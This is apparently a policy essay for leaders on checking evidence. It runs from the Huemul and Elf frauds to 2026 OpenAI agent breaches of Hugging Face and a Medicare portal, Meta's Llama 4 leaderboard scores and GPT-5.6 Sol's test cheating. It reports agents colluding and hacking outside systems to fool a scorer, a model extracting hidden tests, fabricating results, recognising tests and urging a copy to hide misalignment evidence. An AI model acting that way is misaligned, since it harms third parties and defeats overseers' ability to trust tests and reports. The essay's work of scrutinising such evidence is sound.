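The cost is uncertain too. An estimate from the time was 62.5 million pesos, or about $15 million, while ITER gives nearly €250 million in today's money. Mayo gives $300 million at mid-1950s values, twenty times the original estimate. He took the figure from a memoir published in 2003, and it is more probably in 2003 dollars.

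### The oil-sniffing aircraft

The French fraud followed a longer history of failure. Aldo Bonassoli, an electrician at an Italian telephone company, and Alain de Villegas, a Belgian count, had started with a machine for removing salt from seawater. When it did not work as expected, they turned to a device for finding underground water. Crosby Kelly, a potential backer in New York, said he would pay only after they proved it worked, and he never invested. After oil prices quadrupled in the crisis that began in October 1973, de Villegas announced that the device could also find oil. The Italian industrialist Carlo Pesenti paid for trials in South Africa, but pulled out by the end of 1975 because of the cost. The borehole there reached 6,000 metres without finding oil.

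In 1976 the two men got an introduction to Elf, an almost completely state-controlled French oil company. Elf had little crude oil of its own and badly wanted to find some. Bonassoli claimed that his invention detected gravity waves from large hidden masses, such as oil fields or even submarines. One machine, called Delta, worked from an aircraft and printed its results on paper. The other, Omega, worked at closer range and displayed its results on a television screen. Bonassoli said scientists might steal his ideas, so he would demonstrate the machines only if none were present, and Elf agreed to this condition.

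Between 30 April and 7 May 1976, Elf officials flew with the machines over oil fields the company already knew about. The equipment sat behind curtains, lights flashed, and the machines produced maps that closely matched published surveys. The officials, among them Elf's founder Pierre Guillaumat, were impressed. That May, Elf signed a contract for 200 million Swiss francs, about $80 million, for two years' exclusive use. A second contract, for 250 million francs, was to follow in 1978. Elf's board of directors apparently knew nothing about the deal.

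President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing heard about the devices in June 1976, after Elf had signed the contracts, which he also knew about. His prime minister, Raymond Barre, found out four months later, when Elf needed his signature to send the money abroad.

The maps looked right because Bonassoli had copied them. Elf's staff gave him earlier surveys of the areas he was about to fly over. He redrew them by hand, and a photocopier inside one of the cabinets printed the copies. Over a known oil field, a fake detector could therefore produce as good a map as a working one. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the two pass rates were about equal, so their ratio was close to 1. Successful flights over known fields, however many, should not have changed anyone's odds that the device worked.

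Drilling for new oil was a much better test, and the machines failed it every time. But a clear result is of little use if the person who failed the test can decide afterwards what the failure means, and Elf let Bonassoli explain the failures. He said his device was "too accurate" and needed more development, and his contacts at the company remained confident.

Albin Chalandon, who succeeded Guillaumat, supported the project at first, but then he reviewed its documents and found that the tests had produced no usable results. In May 1979 he brought in the physicist Jules Horowitz, head of research and development at France's atomic energy agency.

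Without inspecting the machine, Horowitz asked Bonassoli which everyday objects Omega could detect through a wall. After two failed attempts, Bonassoli agreed that it could easily detect a metal ruler. Horowitz took one behind the wall and bent it into an L, out of sight. Omega produced a sheet of paper with a short line on it, and Horowitz came back and held up the bent ruler.

The trick worked because Bonassoli could not know the right answer, and because he had already said the task was easy, so he could not easily invent an excuse afterwards. Anyone at Elf could have done the same three years earlier without knowing any physics. A month later, another demonstration showed that the pictures came from inside the box. By then Elf had spent more than $150 million.

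### Who chose the test

The two frauds had a good deal in common:

| | Huemul Island | Elf's oil detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the test | Richter, until the inspection of September 1952 | Bonassoli, until Horowitz's visit in May 1979 |
| Who controlled the instruments | Richter | Bonassoli, who kept them behind curtains |
| Who had a reputation at stake | Perón, who had announced success to the world | Guillaumat, who led Elf when it signed, and Giscard, who knew of the contracts |
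| Which specialists were absent | Argentine physicists such as Gaviola | All scientists, at Bonassoli's request |
| What exposed the failure | A run without fuel, and detectors that belonged to the inspectors | An object whose shape Bonassoli did not know |

More knowledge of physics might not have saved either leader. Perón thought he had "a pretty good idea of the subject" after Richter's half-hour talk, which probably made him easier to deceive. An inventor can clearly explain a machine that doesn't work. Kelly didn't need to understand the water detector to keep his money, because he asked for proof first.

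In both cases, the decisive test came after someone new took charge. Neither Iraolagoitía nor Chalandon had made the original decision to back the project, so each had less to lose by questioning it. Each also brought in a sceptic who was free to do something the inventor had not planned.

The failure of the first Argentine review shows that examiners' freedom and skill may not be enough to persuade a leader. Isnardi and Collo were competent and their doubts were justified, but Perón could dismiss them as political enemies. Balseiro's findings were harder to dismiss because Perón's own government had sent for him. A leader who wants an honest answer could choose his examiners before there are any results, when he has less reason to prefer one answer.

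Perón's public announcement made it embarrassing for him to admit a mistake, but it also alerted physicists abroad, who started criticising the claim within weeks. The French government avoided that criticism by keeping its project secret, and the secrecy outlasted the project. In 1979 François Giquel, an auditor at the Cour des Comptes, France's public audit court, asked why some of Elf's accounts had suddenly grown from a few million francs to hundreds of millions. Giscard told him it was a military secret. In 1982 the court's president, Bernard Beck, destroyed documents on the case.

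Horowitz's test informed the company but not voters or Parliament. The story came out only in December 1983, more than four years after he bent the ruler. The prime minister's office then published a 130-page white paper, *Livre blanc sur l'affaire dite des "avions renifleurs"* (1984). In a report, the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, remarked that it might seem abnormal for every copy of the auditors' report to have vanished from the court's archives, and regretted that the figures Parliament had received for Elf still concealed some of the spending.

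### How far the comparison goes

Richter's and Bonassoli's machines did not do what the two men claimed, so a single well-chosen test could show that. An AI demonstration can be genuine and still mislead. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the models did write the threats. A sceptic like Horowitz could confirm this by running his own version, but he would not learn how often models would write such threats in a real office.

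An AI system's safety is also harder to test than Omega's ability to detect the shape of a ruler. Horowitz knew the right answer before Omega printed anything, and one wrong answer was enough to discredit the machine. An AI system that behaves well in a surprise test might still fail in a situation that nobody thought to try. Unlike Richter's arc, which worked the same way whoever was watching, it may also recognise the test and behave differently.

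A secret project can still be genuine. The United States built the atomic bomb in great secrecy, for presidents who could not check the physics themselves, and the bomb worked. Richter and Bonassoli aroused suspicion more by refusing to let qualified people test their machines, even in private, than by keeping secrets. A developer with secrets to protect can let a few cleared outsiders choose the tests and bring their own instruments without publishing how the system works.

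## A record of harm: the OpenAI agent breaches of 2026

In the summer of 2026, politicians had to deal with AI failures that nobody had staged. On 16 July Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and visiting websites. Five days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said its own agents had broken in during a test of hacking skill, in which they should have had no internet access. In September the Australian government learned that in June another OpenAI agent had got into a website of Medicare, the national health insurance system.

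### The two breaches

The test that led to the Hugging Face attack gave each agent a software hacking problem to solve. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a place to leave one another messages and soon began working on joint projects. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

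The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the day after the breach was announced, to find out whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about something else, and the next day its staff traced the attack to OpenAI's own test.

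The Australian breach was smaller. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body, then hacked a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal holds no records about individuals, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

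OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and opened with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI learns what its agents did | 20 July | by 12 August |
| Victim learns of the breach | by 16 July, from its own monitoring | 10–11 September, from OpenAI's e-mail |
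| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | late September |

### What an outsider can confirm

A politician needs no technical training to follow this table, which lists dates and victims who can say what happened. The breaches also prove that agents have harmed people outside the test they were taking, which Anthropic's blackmail test could not do. They don't show how often this happens. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review covering billions of agent runs, so even hundreds of breaches would be a tiny share of the total.

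The Hugging Face attack would have been very hard to invent, because Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini found Hugging Face's account more specific, with code and evidence from its own systems. An official with some technical help could check the two accounts for contradictions. But the companies were working together by the time they published them, and OpenAI's first statement included friendly remarks from Hugging Face's chief executive, so the 16 July announcement is the most independent part of the record.

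Outsiders could confirm less of the Medicare breach. By 15 September, staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had established that the weakness OpenAI described was real, but they were checking OpenAI's own account. At the October hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

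A leader can usually trust that a reported breach happened, at least when the victim confirms it, but can trust a clean record much less. A company needs the victim's cooperation to invent a breach, but it can hide a real one by keeping quiet if the victim hasn't noticed.

### Three explanations for the same attack

The record doesn't settle why the agents attacked Hugging Face. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its preliminary findings were that the agents had wanted the test answers. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers but believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A politician who acted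 in the week of OpenAI's statement would have had the wrong motive in mind.

There is evidence that the agents had misaligned goals. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then returned to the goal of finding a solution. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded some agents for cheating, which may have taught the model to behave this way.

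But the test was also badly set up. Its 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR says some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure how well the agents could hack, and let them work on a problem for far longer than its customers can run them.

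Ordinary human error also contributed. One team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. When agent activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board.

All three explanations could be true at once, and OpenAI's August account includes elements of each. The differences matter to a leader because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the main problem was a broken test, the developer can repair it. But if training made the agents willing to attack strangers, the same willingness may appear in products that were never part of that test. Different explanations also suit different people, since a company that wants to resume work would rather blame the test, and a safety institute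 would rather blame the model's goals.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. But he was describing how the agent behaved on Hugging Face's servers, and he could not see how OpenAI had trained it.

METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. As The Decoder reported, investigators would need to rerun the models in similar situations, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They could then, for example, give the same agents only solvable problems. If the agents stopped attacking other companies, the broken test would look like the main cause, although agents still prone to such attacks might have had less reason to attempt them.

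A leader could ask to see the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which he can read himself. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left them out. As with staged tests, the case for misaligned goals would be weaker if the instructions pushed the agents to succeed at any cost.

### Keeping an incident off the record

Late disclosure is the simplest way to make a record look better. OpenAI had logged the Medicare breach within about 54 days, but took another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It e-mailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to those affected. This may well be true, but a company that was stalling would give the same reason. A disclosure deadline that starts when staff first suspect a breach would apply whatever the company's reason for waiting.

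Part of the delay was within the government. After the e-mail, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The released messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A leader's own office may therefore have an interest in when an incident becomes public.

Narrow definitions can leave an incident uncounted even when no one hides it. On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. A month later its technical report described how a model related to Astra, the next model OpenAI planned to release, had created an administrator's login inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The first statement covered only Hugging Face, so the two are consistent, but someone who read it quickly could have concluded that models related to OpenAI's next product had no such problems.

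The scope of an investigation can have the same effect. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's response, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR therefore could not judge whether staff should have acted on the warnings in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions noted in the report.

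METR disclosed that it took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It also said it had considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it softened them. But a leader who needs a frank report should prefer investigators who don't depend on the company's goodwill for future access.

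A company can also draw attention to a supplier by describing the supplier's mistake accurately and leaving out its own. In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software. The flaw was real, and OpenAI reported it to the firm. But the statement left out that OpenAI's own staff had seen agents on the internet in May. The dates of internal alerts would reveal such an omission, so there is good reason to ask for them.

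A company that never searches for incidents can honestly report none, which makes not looking the safest way to hide them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its old records. In late July it reported finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's accounts. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day on the search. At the same Australian hearing, Anthropic said it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, but the value of that answer depends on how thoroughly it had searched.

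### When more reports mean fewer breaches

A leader who sees the number of reports rise may think that AI systems are becoming more dangerous. But the number depends on two things:

reports = breaches × share of breaches that the company finds and reports

Suppose a company improves both its models and its monitoring (the figures are invented):

| | Breaches | Share found and reported | Reports |
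|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Second year | 50 | 60% | 30 |

Reports have tripled although breaches have halved. If the leader punishes the company for the increase, its staff will learn to search less.

The leader never sees the true number of breaches, but outsiders can help him estimate it. Suppose independent researchers find 10 breaches each year by their own methods. In the first year, only one of their 10 is already in the company's records. That suggests the company finds about a tenth of all breaches, so its 10 reports imply a total of about 100. In the second year, six of the researchers' 10 are in the records, so the company's 30 reports imply a total of about 50.

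Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the most conspicuous breaches, the overlap will be inflated and the estimate will be too low. An overlap of one breach is also too small for a precise estimate. Even so, the leader learns more by asking "how many of the breaches that outsiders found did you already know about?" than by asking how many breaches there were.

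The comparison is possible only if outsiders are looking for breakouts. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that AI companies had disclosed some of the year's breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them.

### The waiting lists at Phoenix

Tying managers' rewards to a record can make the record less reliable. The US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted patients to get an appointment within 14 days, and it based managers' bonuses and pay rises partly on waiting times. In 2014 Sam Foote, a doctor who had retired from the department's Phoenix hospital, accused the hospital of hiding its real delays.

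The department's inspector general checked a sample of 226 patients and published interim findings that May. The hospital had reported that these patients waited an average of 24 days for a first primary-care appointment, but the true average was 115. Another 1,700 veterans needed an appointment but were not on the official waiting list. Eric Shinseki, the department's secretary, resigned two days later.

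Part of the method was for clerks to enter a later date than the one the patient wanted. The computer measured the wait from the entered date, so this shortened the recorded wait. In a national audit that June, 13% of scheduling staff said someone had told them to enter a different date from the one the patient had requested. Shinseki, a former general, could understand a waiting time as well as anyone, but that did not protect him, because the number was false before it reached him.

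The inspectors exposed the fraud by comparing the record with what had happened to the patients. A sample of 226 was enough because most of the patients had waited too long. AI breaches are so rare among billions of runs that a random sample that size would almost certainly contain none. An inspector at an AI company would do better to sample the alerts that staff had closed without taking action, such as the one on 27 June.

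### What politicians did with the record

On 23 July, within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies with the most expensive and profitable AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

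The bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack, the event that made it urgent, and a non-specialist could easily miss this gap. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible.

A kill switch would not have helped much during the attack either. OpenAI could have stopped its own test, but didn't know until a week later that it needed to. The duty to report seems more useful. If a breach like the Medicare one had happened in America, the law covered tests, and the 15 days ran from discovery, OpenAI would have missed the deadline by about two weeks.

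The White House took longer to take a position. In July an official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI’s ‘rogue’ AI incident*. In mid-September President Donald Trump told a technology conference by telephone that "the whole thing is a hoax".

Trump's "hoax" remark was about warnings that AI would take over the world, not about the Hugging Face attack, which nobody disputes. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* also gives his reasons. He compared data centres to oil and said they make people and states wealthy. He accepted that "we have to be careful", but did not think this justified stopping an industry. Someone could accept all the facts about both breaches and still agree with him on that point, since neither breach killed anyone and the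 benefits he expects are large. But the breaches are evidence that agents can act outside their instructions.

On 12 November the president's AI task force discussed how to get more incidents reported. Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Defense Department's head of technology, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The group also considered how banks, energy companies and other critical services could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The administration had not announced any mandatory reporting by mid-November.

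There is a good case for protecting those who report breaches. A bank that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet, and the Phoenix hospital shows how staff may behave when a bad number costs them money. But the protections under discussion were for victims of attacks, and in Australia the victim didn't know it had been attacked, so only the developer could have reported the breach. A rule could spare developers that report promptly and punish those that conceal or delay, which would give their staff less reason to avoid looking for breaches. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, might have helped to design such a rule, but it isn't on the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported experts' concern that without CISA the group could struggle to work with critical services.

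Australia may act sooner. Its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. In the United States, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended. Democrats won majorities in both houses that month and have promised to investigate AI companies from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Their committees will be able to subpoena OpenAI, as Alabama's attorney general did in August, and could demand the agents' instructions and the alerts that staff dismissed.

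## Test scores: Llama 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Before anything goes wrong, most of what a leader hears about an AI system comes as a test score. A score is short, and he can compare it with last year's or a competitor's. But a company's staff can choose which score he sees, as Meta's staff did when the company launched Llama 4 in April 2025. An AI system can also cheat on a test, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did when outsiders tested it in June 2026. Both tests measured how well a model does a task, not how safely it behaves, but safety scores have the same weaknesses and some of their own.

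### Meta's second place

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then works out a rating for each model from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. On the site's scale:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model 100 points ahead of another should therefore win about 64% of their contests, and a model 17 points ahead about 52%.

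Meta, the owner of Facebook, released two Llama 4 models and announced a rating of 1417 for the larger one, Maverick. That put Maverick second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Researchers then noticed in Meta's documents that the rating belonged to a version "optimized for conversationality", which Meta had not released.

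Meta had partly disclosed this. Its launch announcement, which Willison quoted, attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version". But even Willison, who follows such launches closely, told The Verge that second place had impressed him and that he was annoyed with himself for not reading the small print. He called the score worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that earned it.

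LMArena, which runs the site and is now called Arena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When the site adjusted for length and formatting, the model dropped from second to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April, a week after the launch. The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, so the gap of 30 places probably overstates the difference in quality. Still, a buyer who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have received a different model from the one tested.

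A politician reading the announcement could see a rating and a rank but had to trust that they described the product. After Meta published the model, it was easy to show that the rated version was different, because anyone could enter the published one in the same contest.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model, though The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the more serious accusation that Meta had trained its models on the test questions. He said "that's simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed the uneven quality on early problems at the services running the models. The denial may be true, but it doesn't cover the choice of model for Chatbot Arena. A leader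 who heard only that Meta had denied cheating could easily think the denial covered both.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's test results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks [standard tests] to give better results". LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

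LeCun was not neutral. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he was at odds with Meta's new AI leadership and had said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama. The public record supports what he said about Chatbot Arena, but little besides his word supports what he said about the other benchmarks.

LeCun's account also leaves open what Zuckerberg knew before the launch. If he found out afterwards, he learned that the score was misleading no earlier than the public did, even though he ran the company and could have questioned any of the engineers. A minister has far less access to the engineers. The Verge, citing a report in The Information, wrote that Meta had repeatedly postponed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations. Staff in that position have a strong reason to look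 for a higher score.

### The best of 27

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sampled contests on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies the unnamed models belonged to. It counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 launch, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and the start-up Reka had one. A company could withdraw any of these versions without publishing its rating. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began asking questions when its own model seemed to appear in too few contests.

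Picking the best of many versions raises the published score even if none is better than the rest. Suppose all 27 were equally good. Their ratings would still differ by luck, because each depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. Statisticians measure this spread in standard deviations. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of ratings will be within one standard deviation of the true level. A reference table, *Expected values of normal order statistics*, gives the amount by which the luckiest version should exceed its true level:

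| Equally good versions tested | Expected luck of the best one, in standard deviations | In rating points, if one standard deviation is 11 | With four times as many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 11 |

The figure of 11 points comes from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, one standard deviation is about 11 points. Quadrupling the number of votes halves the standard deviation, which gives the last column.

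Arena replied to the paper that the identical pair's margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that can discard its unlucky ratings benefits from that noise. Arena's stronger objection was that the paper's simulation used a spread of ratings the authors had chosen themselves. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so neither figure is reliable. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote.

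Luck probably explains little of Maverick's second place. The experimental version wrote in a style that voters liked, and new voters would presumably have liked it too. Collecting fresh votes corrects for a lucky draw, but a specially tuned model would keep its advantage.

LMArena's first response to the paper disappointed Willison because he thought it skipped the main point, that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the best score. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 limits the leaderboard to publicly available models. If a model gathered its votes before release, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several private versions, and the published ranking doesn't show how many they discarded. Arena says it had always published results only for publicly available models, yet the experimental Maverick had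 reached second place.

Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues trained one model with no examples from Chatbot Arena and another with 70% of its examples from there. On a fixed set of similar questions, the first model won 23.5% of contests and the second won 49.9%, but the second did little better on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI judge had marked this test, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. It does show that a developer can make a model much better at one kind of test without improving it much at other tasks.

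Selecting the best result can likewise make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 27 versions of a model all misbehave in 5% of cases, and a team tests each on 400 cases (the figures are invented). The versions will fail 20 times on average, but the luckiest will fail only about 12 times, and the team can truthfully report a failure rate of 3%. If someone then tests that version on 400 new cases, it should fail about 20 times. A leader can order this second test without understanding the statistics.

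### The task length GPT-5.6 Sol could manage

METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test contains over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this general form to the results:

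chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half, so h is the time horizon.

METR warns against taking an "eight-hour horizon" to mean that an agent can do a day's work in any office, a mistake a politician could easily make. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and the human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the job. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

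In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software set-up.

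METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated what the horizon would be under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | What this assumes | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | Sol could not have done those tasks honestly | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | Sol would have done about as well on them as on comparable tasks | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
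| Count them as successes | Finding a loophole is as good as doing the task | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which casts doubt on the two larger values however the cheating attempts are counted. It does not consider any of the three values robust.

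A leader who asked how uncertain the 11.3-hour estimate was would hear "between 5 and 40 hours", a wider range than METR's usual margin of about a factor of two in each direction. That range accounts only for chance variation in which tasks METR used and how the runs turned out, not for the choice of scoring rule, which could move the estimate to 270 hours.

The true horizon could also be lower than 11.3 hours. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Any cheating that this process missed counted as honest success and raised the estimate.

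Subordinates could support very different requests by choosing which of these numbers to quote. A company official who wants approval for a launch can quote 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. An agency seeking money to defend against AI can quote 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. Both figures come from the same METR post, so an aide who checked the citation would find it accurate.

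METR concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures and partly on the assumption that Sol had not broken the trend, which tests like this one are largely meant to check.

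The finding that the model cheated may be more useful to non-specialists than its time horizon. They can understand that a model broke the rules to get a better score, and they can ask an engineer with no stake in the result to confirm it from a few transcripts. They should be more careful with the rate of cheating, because METR thinks it also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

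### Reading a low failure rate

A model can't solve a difficult problem by pretending to. Once reviewers have ruled out cheating, a high capability score is therefore good evidence of ability. Safety tests usually look for the absence of bad behaviour, which can have several causes. Three invented models could all misbehave in 1% of test cases:

| | Misbehaviour in real use | Reason the test finds only 1% |
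|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% of cases | It behaves the same way everywhere |
| Model B | 10% of cases | It recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those |
| Model C | 10% of difficult cases, no easy ones | Nine in ten of the test cases are easy |

More test cases of the same kind would not separate these models.

OpenAI tried to make its testing more like real use with a method it calls deployment simulation. According to Transformer, researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model and have the new model respond instead. These cases should contain fewer signs of a test, and they are about as difficult as ordinary work. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up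 research results.

OpenAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than for earlier models but called the absolute number low. Whether one in 400 is low depends on how many tasks people give the model. A million tasks a day (an invented figure) would produce 2,500 such cases daily. The rate could also differ for customers, who may set other kinds of task and notice fewer mistakes than an AI company's employees.

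Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, found that Sol remarked far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so, a possibility OpenAI's system card also raises. Counting a model's remarks can't settle which explanation is right, and METR did see Sol reason about the test environment.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which METR took as a sign that the company would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. The inference is weak for a model that hides its behaviour well, because a monitor that catches clumsy concealment may miss skilful concealment. METR recognises this and says it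 could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, since they may have learned to evade detection.

If many visible faults are partly reassuring and few are partly alarming, a leader can't judge a model by the number of faults alone. He also needs to know why the number fell. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, because such training puts pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. So when a company reports that a monitor now finds almost nothing, a leader could ask whether the company also used that monitor in training. He would have to trust the answer unless someone outside the company could inspect the training. METR says a conventional test before release can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

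### Questions for whoever brings the score

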